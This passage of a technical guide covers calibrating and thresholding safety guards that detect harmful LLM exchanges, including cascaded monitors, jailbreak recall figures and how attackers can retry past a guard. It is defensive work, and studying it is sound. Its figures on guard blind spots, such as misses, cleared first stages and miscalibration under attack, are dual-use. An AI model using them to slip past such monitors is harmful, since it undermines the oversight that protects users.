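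Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the examples by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group contains a smaller share of harmful cases. Because it assumes so little, it needs the most labels of the four methods. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression each need to be effective, and a rough calculation shows why the amounts differ. Isotonic regression estimates each group's probability using only the examples in that group. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 exchanges. Platt scaling is the safer choice here because a single group would use up most of the example's labelled set.

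### What happens to the ranking

Any strictly increasing map g leaves the ranking and the ROC curve unchanged, as raising scores to the tenth power did in the earlier example. A score s reaches a threshold t exactly when g(s) reaches g(t), so only the threshold's value changes. Under the Platt map above, a threshold of 0.70 becomes 0.31. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration are all strictly increasing as long as the fitted slopes are positive. A guard that catches too little at a 1% false-positive rate will therefore catch just as little at that rate after calibration with any of these methods.

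This holds for a map applied to the final score, but not for maps applied to separate sources before the developer adds them up.

Isotonic regression is different because its staircase has flat steps. Take six exchanges with these scores.

| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | benign | benign | harmful | benign | harmful | harmful |
| After isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

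With the original scores, the developer can flag any number of the top exchanges from one to six, but with the isotonic probabilities only two, four or six. The tie at the top is the most damaging for a guard. Every exchange that outscores the highest-scoring benign example gets a probability of 1, and a developer with a strict limit on false alarms needs to distinguish among those exchanges. Recalibrating again can't separate them, because any map gives equal inputs equal outputs. A developer who wants isotonic probabilities for reports can avoid the problem by still setting the threshold on the original score.

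### Calibrating without labels

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It first runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space or "N/A", and treats the output as the guard's built-in bias. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 gave a single space a 98.9% probability of being safe, and so a 1.1% probability of being unsafe. The method divides the guard's "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities for each later text by those for the blank input. A text with a 10% probability of being unsafe gets 0.10 / 0.011 = 9.09 for "unsafe" and 0.90 / 0.989 = 0.91 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to one gives a 91% probability of being unsafe.

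In logits, this adds 4.5 to every score. It is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a constant taken from one blank input, so it also does not change the ranking.

On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five guards by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it worsened most guards' calibration. One objection to the method is that a blank message is harmless, so WildGuard's 99.5% confidence that a space is safe may be correct. The method treats that confidence as bias and offsets it by raising the estimated risk of every other text.

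Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates the bias from the average prediction on a batch of unlabelled texts. On SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are harmful, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%. They suspect that differences in the mix of classes mislead the method. Live traffic is just as one-sided, but towards harmless prompts, so batch calibration is a poor fit for the guard in the example.

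### How well calibrated guards are

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks, and every guard had an average ECE above 10%, the researchers' threshold for poor calibration. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, and several of the guards now have successors.

On jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, WildGuard had the highest F1 score of the guards tested, 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) On HarmBench prompts without jailbreaks, its ECE was only 6.3%.

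WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% shows that its scores can't be read as probabilities under attack. It doesn't show that the guard fails under attack, and it isn't the share of prompts on which the guard was confidently wrong. If all the jailbreak prompts are harmful, as the collection's purpose suggests, precision is 100% and an F1 of 92.8% implies a recall of 87%. The missed prompts can then account for at most 13 points of the ECE. The other 21 or more must come from prompts that WildGuard flagged correctly, but with scores well below 1. For example, a guard that scored every harmful prompt 0.65 would flag them all at a threshold of 0.50 and still have an ECE of 35%.

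Temperature scaling helped the guards a little, and more when the labelled examples resembled the test data. Fitting the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording, lowered Llama Guard's ECE on prompts from another benchmark, WildGuardMix, from 28.6% to 26.0%. Fitting it on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered the ECE to 19.9%. The remaining error was still large, probably because Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in that benchmark, and temperature scaling cannot move a score from below 0.50 to above it.

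A newer comparison comes from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that tests its authors' own model, LLaDA-Guard. The model classifies text by reconstruction rather than by predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe". It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods estimates the log likelihood ratio, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability, assuming the two classes are equally common.

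The researchers compared 13 guards on seven datasets. The table gives averages for five of the guards. The last column gives their ECE on PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | ECE on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 | 23.8% |
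| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 | 23.5% |

LLaDA-Guard was best on all three averages. Llama Guard 4 had a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard, but its negative log-likelihood was more than three times as high, which suggests that it gave some wrong answers with extreme confidence.

Lek and colleagues also measured such errors directly, as the share of all test examples that a guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. In their plot of this rate against ECE, LLaDA-Guard is low on both, while Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both even though it ranks texts very well. These errors are the hardest to fix by changing the threshold. The guard flags a benign exchange scored above 0.90 at any threshold up to 0.90, and it catches a harmful one scored below 0.10 only if the threshold is also below 0.10.

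On PHTest, five of the other guards were better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard, a weakness the average doesn't show. This matters in live use because nearly all of a chat assistant's traffic is benign, so a guard's calibration on benign text determines almost all of its expected calibration error (ECE).

Another preprint, *Safety-Flag* (2026), tested general-purpose language models as moderators and found that calibration can differ greatly between harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, many of which it wrongly flagged, so the pooled figure of 37% is far from both. Choosing the moderator with the lowest pooled ECE, OLMo-2-7B at 13%, would have meant choosing the one with the highest miss rate among the models ranked. For every model, the confidence it stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the probabilities computed from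 its next-word predictions, though much coarser. That is mildly encouraging for the example's judge, which also states its confidence.

### Correcting for the base rate

A map fitted on the labelled set produces probabilities for a population in which 60 of every 460 exchanges are harmful. In live traffic only one in 10,000 is. The correction uses odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

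live odds = fitted odds × (base-rate odds in traffic / base-rate odds in the labelled set)

A calibrated probability of 0.90 means odds of 9. The labelled set has odds of 60/400, or 0.15, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 / 0.15 = 60. The odds in traffic are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these by 60 gives odds of 0.006, a probability of about 0.6%.

| Probability fitted on the labelled set | Probability in live traffic |
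|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07% |
| 0.90 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 6.2% |
| 0.999 | 40% |
| 0.9999 | 87% |

The correction subtracts 7.3 from every logit, so it doesn't change the ranking. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, a preprint on detecting attacks on computer networks, points out that temperature scaling can't in general make this correction. Correcting for a change of base rate requires adding a constant to the logits, and temperature scaling only multiplies them.

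The bottom rows of the table are extrapolated, so the developer is relying on the fitted curve to keep its shape far beyond the data. An exchange in live traffic must have a likelihood ratio above about 10,000 to be more likely harmful than benign. A sample of 400 benign exchanges is too small to show that a score is 10,000 times rarer among benign exchanges than among harmful ones.

The correction also assumes that only the base rate differs between the labelled set and live use, so harmful and benign exchanges must each have the same distribution of scores in both. If the developer filled the benign half of the labelled set with difficult questions about malware and chemistry, the fitted probabilities will be too low for ordinary traffic, because benign exchanges there get high scores less often. Harmful examples written by hired testers may differ from real attacks in ways that are harder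 to predict.

Santillana measured what happens when this assumption fails. On a day of denial-of-service attacks, an isotonic map fitted on earlier data lowered the network detector's Brier score from 0.125 to 0.056. On a day of port scans, a kind of attack missing from the training data, the same approach lowered the ECE only from 0.553 to 0.549. Methods that estimate the base rate from unlabelled traffic put the share of attacks that day at 4% or less, when the true share was 55.5%. These results come from network records rather than conversations, but a new kind of jailbreak could cause the same problems for a guard.

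### Why calibrated sources don't make a calibrated guard

The fused score can be badly miscalibrated even if the classifier, the probe and the judge are each perfectly calibrated.

Santillana gives a worst case with two detectors that both always output 0.5. Each is perfectly calibrated because the event it predicts happens half the time. A system that needs the probability of both events might multiply the outputs and get 0.25. But the true probability is 0.5 if the detectors predict the same event and 0 if their events never happen together, so the product is off by 0.25 either way. Santillana concludes that the separate calibration errors alone can't provide a useful limit on the combined error. Detectors in a guard normally predict the same event, a situation Santillana describes as realistic in security.

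Guards more often add or average logits than multiply probabilities, but the same problem arises. Adding works best when the sources are independent, and averaging when they are near-copies, but the developer can't learn how much the sources overlap by calibrating each one separately.

The combined calibration error isn't always larger than the separate ones. Santillana's network detector validly computes the probability of a serious attack by multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that an attack is serious. On one dataset, the two factors had ECEs of 1.4% and 3.8%, and the product had an ECE of 2.6%. On another, the factors had ECEs of 42% and 14%, and the product had 11%. The paper's rule is to combine only yes-or-no decisions across detectors or to measure the combination's calibration directly.

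For the guard in the example, the developer fits the map to the fused score itself. With equal weights on the logits, Platt scaling requires estimating two numbers. The logistic regression from the previous section fits the weights and the map together, with four numbers in all, so it needs no separate map unless a check on other examples shows that its probabilities are off. If the developer fits the weights and the map separately, the map should be fitted to fused scores for exchanges not used to choose the weights, because the weights will look better than they are on their own training examples. Cross-validation allows this without setting aside half of the 60 harmful exchanges. The developer divides the labelled set into five parts, scores each part with weights fitted on the other four, and fits the map to all 460 resulting scores.

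The base-rate correction comes after the map. Any change to a source, a weight or the fusion rule requires refitting the map, even if each source is still calibrated on its own.

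## Choosing where to put the threshold

A calibrated score gives the probability that an exchange is harmful. How high that probability should be before the guard acts depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept to avoid a miss. The table adds two invented operating points to the example. Its last column compares the top row with having no guard, and every other row with the one above it.

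| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms per day | Harmful caught per day | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01% | 45% | 100 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.1% | 70% | 1,000 | 70 | 36 |
| 0.70 | 1% | 90% | 10,000 | 90 | 450 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 95% | 50,000 | 95 | 8,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 produces 9,000 more false alarms a day and catches 20 more harmful exchanges, or 450 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.50 produces 8,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Whichever criterion developers use to choose a threshold, they accept some ratio of this kind, often without seeing the figure.

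### Expected cost

Suppose an exchange has a probability p of being harmful. If a false positive costs cFP and a false negative (a miss) costs cFN, flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × cFN. Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − p) × cFP ≤ p × cFN

Solving for p gives the threshold

t = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/11, or 9.1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, t is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A threshold of 50% is right only when the two errors are equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that it can therefore be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

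These are probabilities in live traffic. On the scale fitted to the labelled set, where 13% of exchanges are harmful, a live probability of 9.1% appears as 0.993, and one of 0.1% as 0.60. A developer who forgot the base-rate correction and applied 0.091 to the fitted probabilities would flag exchanges with as little as a 1 in 15,000 chance of being harmful. Flagging them would be right only if a miss were 15,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

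The developer can also skip the probabilities and add up the daily cost of each operating point, counting a false alarm as 1.

| Threshold | Daily cost if a miss costs 10 | Daily cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.97 | 650 | 55,100 |
| 0.90 | 1,300 | 31,000 |
| 0.70 | 10,100 | 20,000 |
| 0.50 | 50,000 | 55,000 |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the best threshold is 0.97, and a threshold of 0.90 is worse than having no guard. At 1,000 to 1, the best threshold is 0.70. This method suits a guard whose scores rank exchanges well but are too extreme to be read as probabilities. Elkan similarly recommends finding the threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, which have the same fault.

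Both methods need the base rate, and an error in it can change the chosen threshold. If only 10 exchanges a day were harmful instead of 100, the best threshold at 1,000 to 1 would be 0.90, and 0.70 would be slightly worse than having no guard.

Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a cost table published with a German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank's cash is the same after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. The table measures some outcomes against what the bank could have earned and others against what it already had. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome against the situation just before the decision. When correct decisions also have a cost, his general formula replaces cFP and cFN with the extra cost of each error over the correct decision.

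### Caps and floors

Many developers set a limit on false positives instead of quantifying the harm of a miss, then choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. In the example, a 1% limit leads to a threshold of 0.70. The developer doesn't need to know the base rate and can check the limit on unlabelled traffic.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set thresholds this way for the predecessor of the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. One classifier checked users' inputs and another checked the model's outputs. The researchers tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on the false-positive rate. The rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model's on multi-turn WildChat conversations, could be at most 5% on single-turn WildChat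 queries, and could rise by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

The finished system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. In the example, that would be 3,800 extra refusals a day. The system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. An earlier prototype, which put resistance to attack ahead of almost everything else, had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. Better training data and new thresholds both contributed to the drop. These are the company's own measurements, and later staged systems have lower reported refusal rates.

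A cap on the average false-positive rate doesn't control whose exchanges are wrongly flagged. If 1% of benign exchanges came from security researchers, the guard could flag every one of them and still meet a 1% cap. Separate caps for different kinds of text reduce this problem, but Sharma and colleagues still found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

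The reverse criterion is a floor on recall, which suits a developer who has promised to detect a certain share of attacks. The developer picks the highest threshold that reaches the floor and accepts the resulting false-positive rate. Raising the floor in the example from 90% to 95% moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 and adds 40,000 false alarms a day. On harder data, the false-positive rate can be too high for the classifier to be useful. When Santillana tested network-attack detectors on traffic from later days than their training data, catching 95% of attacks meant flagging 57% of benign traffic with his own model and all of it with three standard methods.

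### Weighted error rates and Youden's index

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on several datasets. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on "hard negatives", the harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They reasoned that a guard should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, but may occasionally flag a hard negative. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 influenced the final test scores but not the thresholds.

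With a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate and 5 on the miss rate, one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the false-positive weight is ten times larger. This is because the weights apply to rates, and in the example's traffic one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 exchanges a day, while one percentage point of misses is a single exchange. The weights therefore lead to the same threshold, 0.70, as applying the 1,000-to-1 ratio directly to individual errors.

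The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it because the miss rates were extremely high. The choice of weight considerably affected their results for the selected probe.

| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
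| Weighted test error | 0.88% | 2.64% |

With the lower weight, the probe misses far more attacks but has a much lower weighted error, so weighted errors are comparable only when the weights are the same. The threshold explains only part of the change, because the researchers also used the weighted error to choose the best of 100 training runs.

Youden's index, common in medical testing, is recall minus the false-positive rate. Maximising it gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-positive rate. The index is 0.90 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.89 at 0.70, so the developer would choose 0.50 and get 50,000 false alarms a day. With one harmful exchange for every 9,999 benign ones, weighting the rates equally means counting one miss as much as 9,999 false alarms. That ratio may be right for some harms, but the developer would have reached it without considering the harm.

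### F1 and the make-up of the test set

F1 is a popular metric for comparing guards and choosing thresholds, but it changes with the base rate because it depends partly on precision. The table shows the same four operating points applied to three populations.

| Share harmful | F1 at 0.50 | F1 at 0.70 | F1 at 0.90 | F1 at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced set) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
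| 13% (the labelled set) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.01% (live traffic) | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The best threshold is 0.50 on a balanced set, 0.70 on the labelled set and 0.97 in live traffic. It changes only because the proportion of harmful examples changes; the guard's recall and false-positive rate at each threshold are the same in all three rows. A developer who tuned the threshold on a balanced set would see 95% precision in testing and 0.2% in use.

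Weighting the labelled examples to match the traffic corrects this. Each benign example then represents about 2,500 exchanges a day, and each harmful one about 1.7. But the estimate becomes very unstable, because a single benign example that crosses the threshold adds about 2,500 false alarms a day.

Even at the right base rate, F1 contains a hidden price. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × harmful exchanges caught / (exchanges flagged + harmful exchanges)

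Flagging one more exchange with a probability p of being harmful adds, on average, 2p to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1, so the best threshold is half the maximum F1. If the maximum in live traffic is 0.37, the threshold is about 18%, and a miss counts as only four or five times as bad as a false alarm. A better guard would have a higher maximum F1 and therefore a higher threshold, so a miss would count for even less, although it would do the same harm.

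*Safety-Flag* illustrates how far a single summary figure can diverge from cost. About half of the preprint's test items are harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. The paper compares models by

cost = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate + base rate × cost ratio × miss rate

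where the cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Gemma-2-9B had the highest macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the harmful and benign classes) of the five models in the main ranking. Yet in the paper's grid of base rates and cost ratios, it was cheapest only where half the items were harmful and a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. OLMo was cheapest when harmful items were rare.

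The grid doesn't include the option of using no moderator. When 1% of items are harmful and a missed harmful item counts 10 times as much as a false flag, OLMo's average loss is 0.15 per item, compared with 0.10 for flagging nothing. None of the six models in the grid has a loss below 0.10. However, they all ran at their default decision rule, so a stricter threshold for flagging might make some of them better than no moderator.

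### What happens after a flag

A false alarm does less harm when the guard falls back to a weaker model than when it blocks the response, because the user still gets an answer. A fallback therefore justifies a lower threshold.

If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful blocks, and a wrongful fallback does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful block, then a miss is as harmful as 10,000 wrongful fallbacks. In that case t drops to 0.01%, which is the base rate, so any exchange more suspicious than average should go to the weaker model. The best of the four thresholds becomes 0.50. This assumes that the weaker model can't help with the harmful request. If it could do half the damage, catching the exchange would prevent only as much harm as 5,000 wrongful fallbacks cause. Each extra catch at 0.50 brings 8,000 false alarms, so the developer should return to 0.70.

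When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a query, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happens to roughly 5% of a typical user's queries, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card. Blocking that many queries outright would be much harder to justify. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch shortly after launch, but no longer did a few days later.

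Users also need to know about the fallback. Anthropic had planned to secretly degrade Fable 5's answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced AI models. After strong objections, it replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Users who see the switch can rephrase the question or report a mistake, but they may rely on a degraded answer if they aren't told about it.

Silent logging burdens the user least. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation just after replying and gives it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that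 both missed. The system doesn't block anything itself (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*), so its false alarms mainly take up reviewers' time and intrude on some users' privacy. But the user already has the answer, so a correct flag can only help to prevent further harm.

Stopping an answer while the model is writing it raises a different problem, because the guard checks the same answer many times. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard as a fast guard for text and images. It rereads the answer after every sentence and stops it as soon as the probability of harm reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came 7% of the way through. But the guard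 also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers.

Repeated checks make such a high rate easier to reach. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a benign answer with 20 sentences would have an 18% chance of being cut off. The developer should therefore set a streaming threshold using each complete answer's highest score, not the scores of single checks. Raising ResponseGuard's threshold to 0.56 only slightly reduced the share of harmful answers it stopped, to 94.3%, but the preprint gives no matching figure for benign answers, so a developer can't tell whether the change was worthwhile. Na chose the threshold to intercept harmful answers early, and warns that the benchmark figures are better for comparing guards than for predicting rates in deployment.

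### A middle band for review

A guard can have two thresholds: it allows exchanges below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to a reviewer. Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer is always right. Review is then the cheapest option when

r / cFN < p < 1 − r / cFP

If a wrongful block has a loss of 1, a miss 10 and a review 0.2, the guard should send exchanges with a probability of harm between 2% and 80% to review. Increasing the loss for a miss lowers the bottom of this range but doesn't change the top, so with a loss of 1,000 the range is 0.02% to 80%.

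The review band exists only if the cost of review, r, is less than cFP × cFN / (cFP + cFN), which is the expected cost of an exchange exactly at the single threshold t. If a wrongful block costs 1, this limit is 0.5 when a miss also costs 1, 0.91 when a miss costs 10 and 0.999 when a miss costs 1,000. So when misses are very costly, review is worthwhile for some exchanges whenever it costs less than a wrongful block.

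Staff numbers are likely to limit the review band before this formula does. Suppose the example's guard blocks everything from 0.97 upwards and sends scores between 0.90 and 0.97 to human reviewers. The reviewers receive about 925 exchanges a day, 25 of them harmful. At five minutes each, that is 77 hours of work a day, or about ten people working eight-hour shifts. Compared with blocking everything from 0.90 upwards, this setup catches the same 70 harmful exchanges but wrongly blocks about 100 benign ones instead of 1,000. Extending the band down to 0.70 would catch 20 more harmful exchanges but require more than 100 reviewers.

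Tests suggest that models can identify many of the cases they are likely to get wrong. When Na removed the half of cases about which ResponseGuard was least confident, the model's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The models in *Safety-Flag* improved less, from an average error rate of 26% to 15%, and OLMo still got about 25% of the remaining items wrong. A busy service could not have people review half its traffic. The cases removed in these tests were those with scores nearest to 50%, which suits a service where misses and false alarms are equally harmful. When misses do more harm, most of the band of scores sent for review should lie below 50%.

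Referring uncertain cases for review requires calibrated probabilities. Santillana found that a cut-off for referring such cases transferred poorly from one dataset to another. The review also has to happen before the answer reaches the user. Few users will wait hours for a chatbot's reply, so a live service may use a larger language model as the reviewer. Kramár and colleagues did this with a probe and Gemini, using two thresholds on the probe's score.

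### How much a miss should count

The main argument for blocking less is that false alarms fall mostly on people with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. The researchers note that attack requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending computer systems. Blocking a defender can leave a weakness unrepaired, so some false alarms also reduce security. Critics quoted by Understanding AI feared that Fable 5's original restrictions would hinder academic testing of the model and AI research in the public interest.

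On the other hand, a rare disaster can account for most of the average harm from a miss. If one miss in a million led to a disaster as harmful as ten billion wrongful blocks, the average miss would be as harmful as 10,000 wrongful blocks. In a related argument, Sharma and colleagues focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because a model could give non-experts abilities they would otherwise lack.

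They also argue that one missed answer is rarely enough, because a non-expert needs reliable, detailed help with most steps of a long process. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps would be only 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that works once may well work again. Attackers can also retry. With ten independent attempts against a guard with 90% recall, an attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. How much a miss matters therefore depends on whether the harm needs one answer or many, and on whether the developer bans accounts after repeated flags.

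Mowshowitz defends Fable 5's frequent fallbacks by arguing that Anthropic would not otherwise have released a model this capable. Users would then have used Opus for every query instead of 5% of them. This is a good argument for releasing the model with its guard, but it doesn't show that 5% was the right rate. Elkan's analysis shows that measuring every outcome from a different baseline adds the same amount to every loss, which doesn't change the best threshold.

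A developer can also reduce false alarms by changing what the guard prohibits. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. One reason is that they allow source code analysis and trigger only when users look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Opus 5 is also less capable of cyberattacks than the model underlying Fable 5, so each miss probably does less harm.

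A miss is much worse for some kinds of harm than for others, so one ratio for the whole guard is a poor compromise. A separate score for each kind would let the developer use 1,000 to 1 for weapons and 10 to 1 for spam. But dividing the 60 harmful examples among six kinds would leave only about ten for setting each threshold.

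## Setting the thresholds of a staged guard

Running all three sources on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so many guards are cascades, in which a source that needs little compute checks everything and passes a small share to one that needs more. A cascade has at least two thresholds, and the developer in the example has only the same 60 harmful exchanges for setting them all.

### Two kinds of cascade

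In the simpler kind, the first stage either clears an exchange or escalates it. In the example, the guard would work like this:

1. The probe scores every exchange.
2. If the score is below the escalation threshold, the guard allows the exchange and does nothing more.
3. Otherwise, the text classifier and the judge score it too, and the guard merges the three scores.
4. The guard blocks the exchange if the fused score reaches the final threshold, and otherwise allows it.

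The first stage never blocks anything, so its false alarms use extra computing time but don't stop users from getting an answer. Its threshold can therefore be much lower than that of a probe that blocks exchanges by itself.

In the other kind, the first stage clears, blocks or escalates, using two thresholds like those of the review band in the previous section. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade of this kind from a probe and Gemini. Gemini returned only a verdict, so the probe's two thresholds were the only ones to set.

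In both kinds, a harmful exchange that the first stage clears never reaches the judge, so the system misses it. The share of harmful exchanges that the first stage clears therefore limits the recall of the whole system. At the threshold that Kramár and colleagues set for blocking, their selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks. A cascade that used the same threshold for escalation could catch at most 74% of them, however good its second stage was.

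### Recall and false alarms of the whole system

For a cascade that clears or escalates, the rates are

recall = share of harmful exchanges escalated × share of those that the second stage flags

false-positive rate = share of benign exchanges escalated × share of those that the second stage flags

The last factor in each formula is a conditional rate, which the developer measures only on exchanges that reach the second stage. If the first stage can also block exchanges, the developer adds the share that it blocks outright to each product.

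Suppose running all three sources on everything flags 54 of the 60 harmful exchanges and 4 of the 400 benign ones, as before. In the cascade, the probe escalates 58 harmful exchanges and 24 benign ones, and the second stage flags 53 of those harmful exchanges and 4 of the benign ones. Recall is 58/60 × 53/58 = 88.3%, and the false-positive rate is 24/400 × 4/24 = 1%. The probe clears two harmful exchanges, one of which the full guard would have flagged.

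Now suppose the developer adds an upper threshold, at which the probe immediately blocks 30 harmful exchanges and one benign one. The second stage would have missed one of those 30 and allowed the benign one. Recall returns to 54 out of 60, but the false-positive rate rises to 5 out of 400.

The table shows these rates applied to the example's traffic, assuming the classifier and the judge together cost a tenth of a cent per exchange and the probe costs almost nothing.

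| | All sources on everything | Clear or escalate | Clear, block or escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 88.3% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Harmful exchanges missed per day | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| False alarms per day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Exchanges sent to the second stage per day | (all) | about 60,000 | about 57,500 |
| Cost per day | $1,000 | $60 | $58 |

The simpler cascade saves 94% of the cost and misses about two more harmful exchanges a day. The upper threshold saves only another $2, because so little traffic scores that high, and it adds 2,500 false alarms. When harm is this rare, the main reason to let the first stage block is to catch attacks the second stage would miss. The first stage may have caught such attacks in the system that Kramár and colleagues built, since their probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

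Multiplying rates that were measured separately is a mistake. The probe escalates 6% of benign exchanges, and the full guard flags 1% when it scores all of them. All four benign exchanges that the full guard flags are among the 24 that the probe escalates, so the true number of false alarms is 10,000 a day. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.06%, or 600 a day. Some overlap is certain here because the probe's score is also part of the fused score.

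Multiplying the two rates distorts the estimate of recall much less. It gives 96.7% × 90% = 87%, close to the true 88.3%. As with the "all" rule, the system's recall must lie between the sum of the two rates minus one (86.7%) and the lower of the two (90%). This range is narrow because the first stage escalates nearly all harmful exchanges.

The same limits help interpret published figures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's monitor for biological risks has two tiers, and the first is a fast classifier that checks whether an exchange is about biology. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that, in ChatGPT agent, the fast classifier has a recall of 96% and the reasoning model behind it has a recall of 84%. If the 84% applies only to exchanges that passed the first tier, the whole monitor has a recall of 80.6%. If it applies to all harmful exchanges, the monitor's recall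 is between 80% and 84%. Either way, the monitor misses 16% to 20% of harmful exchanges, compared with 4% for the first tier alone.

According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, OpenAI kept the two tiers for GPT-5.6 and added classifiers that read the model's activations. When the classifiers indicate that a harmful answer is likely, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to determine whether to resume it, so only flagged answers are delayed.

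### Setting the thresholds in order

With few labelled examples, the developer should set the thresholds one at a time, starting with the first stage.

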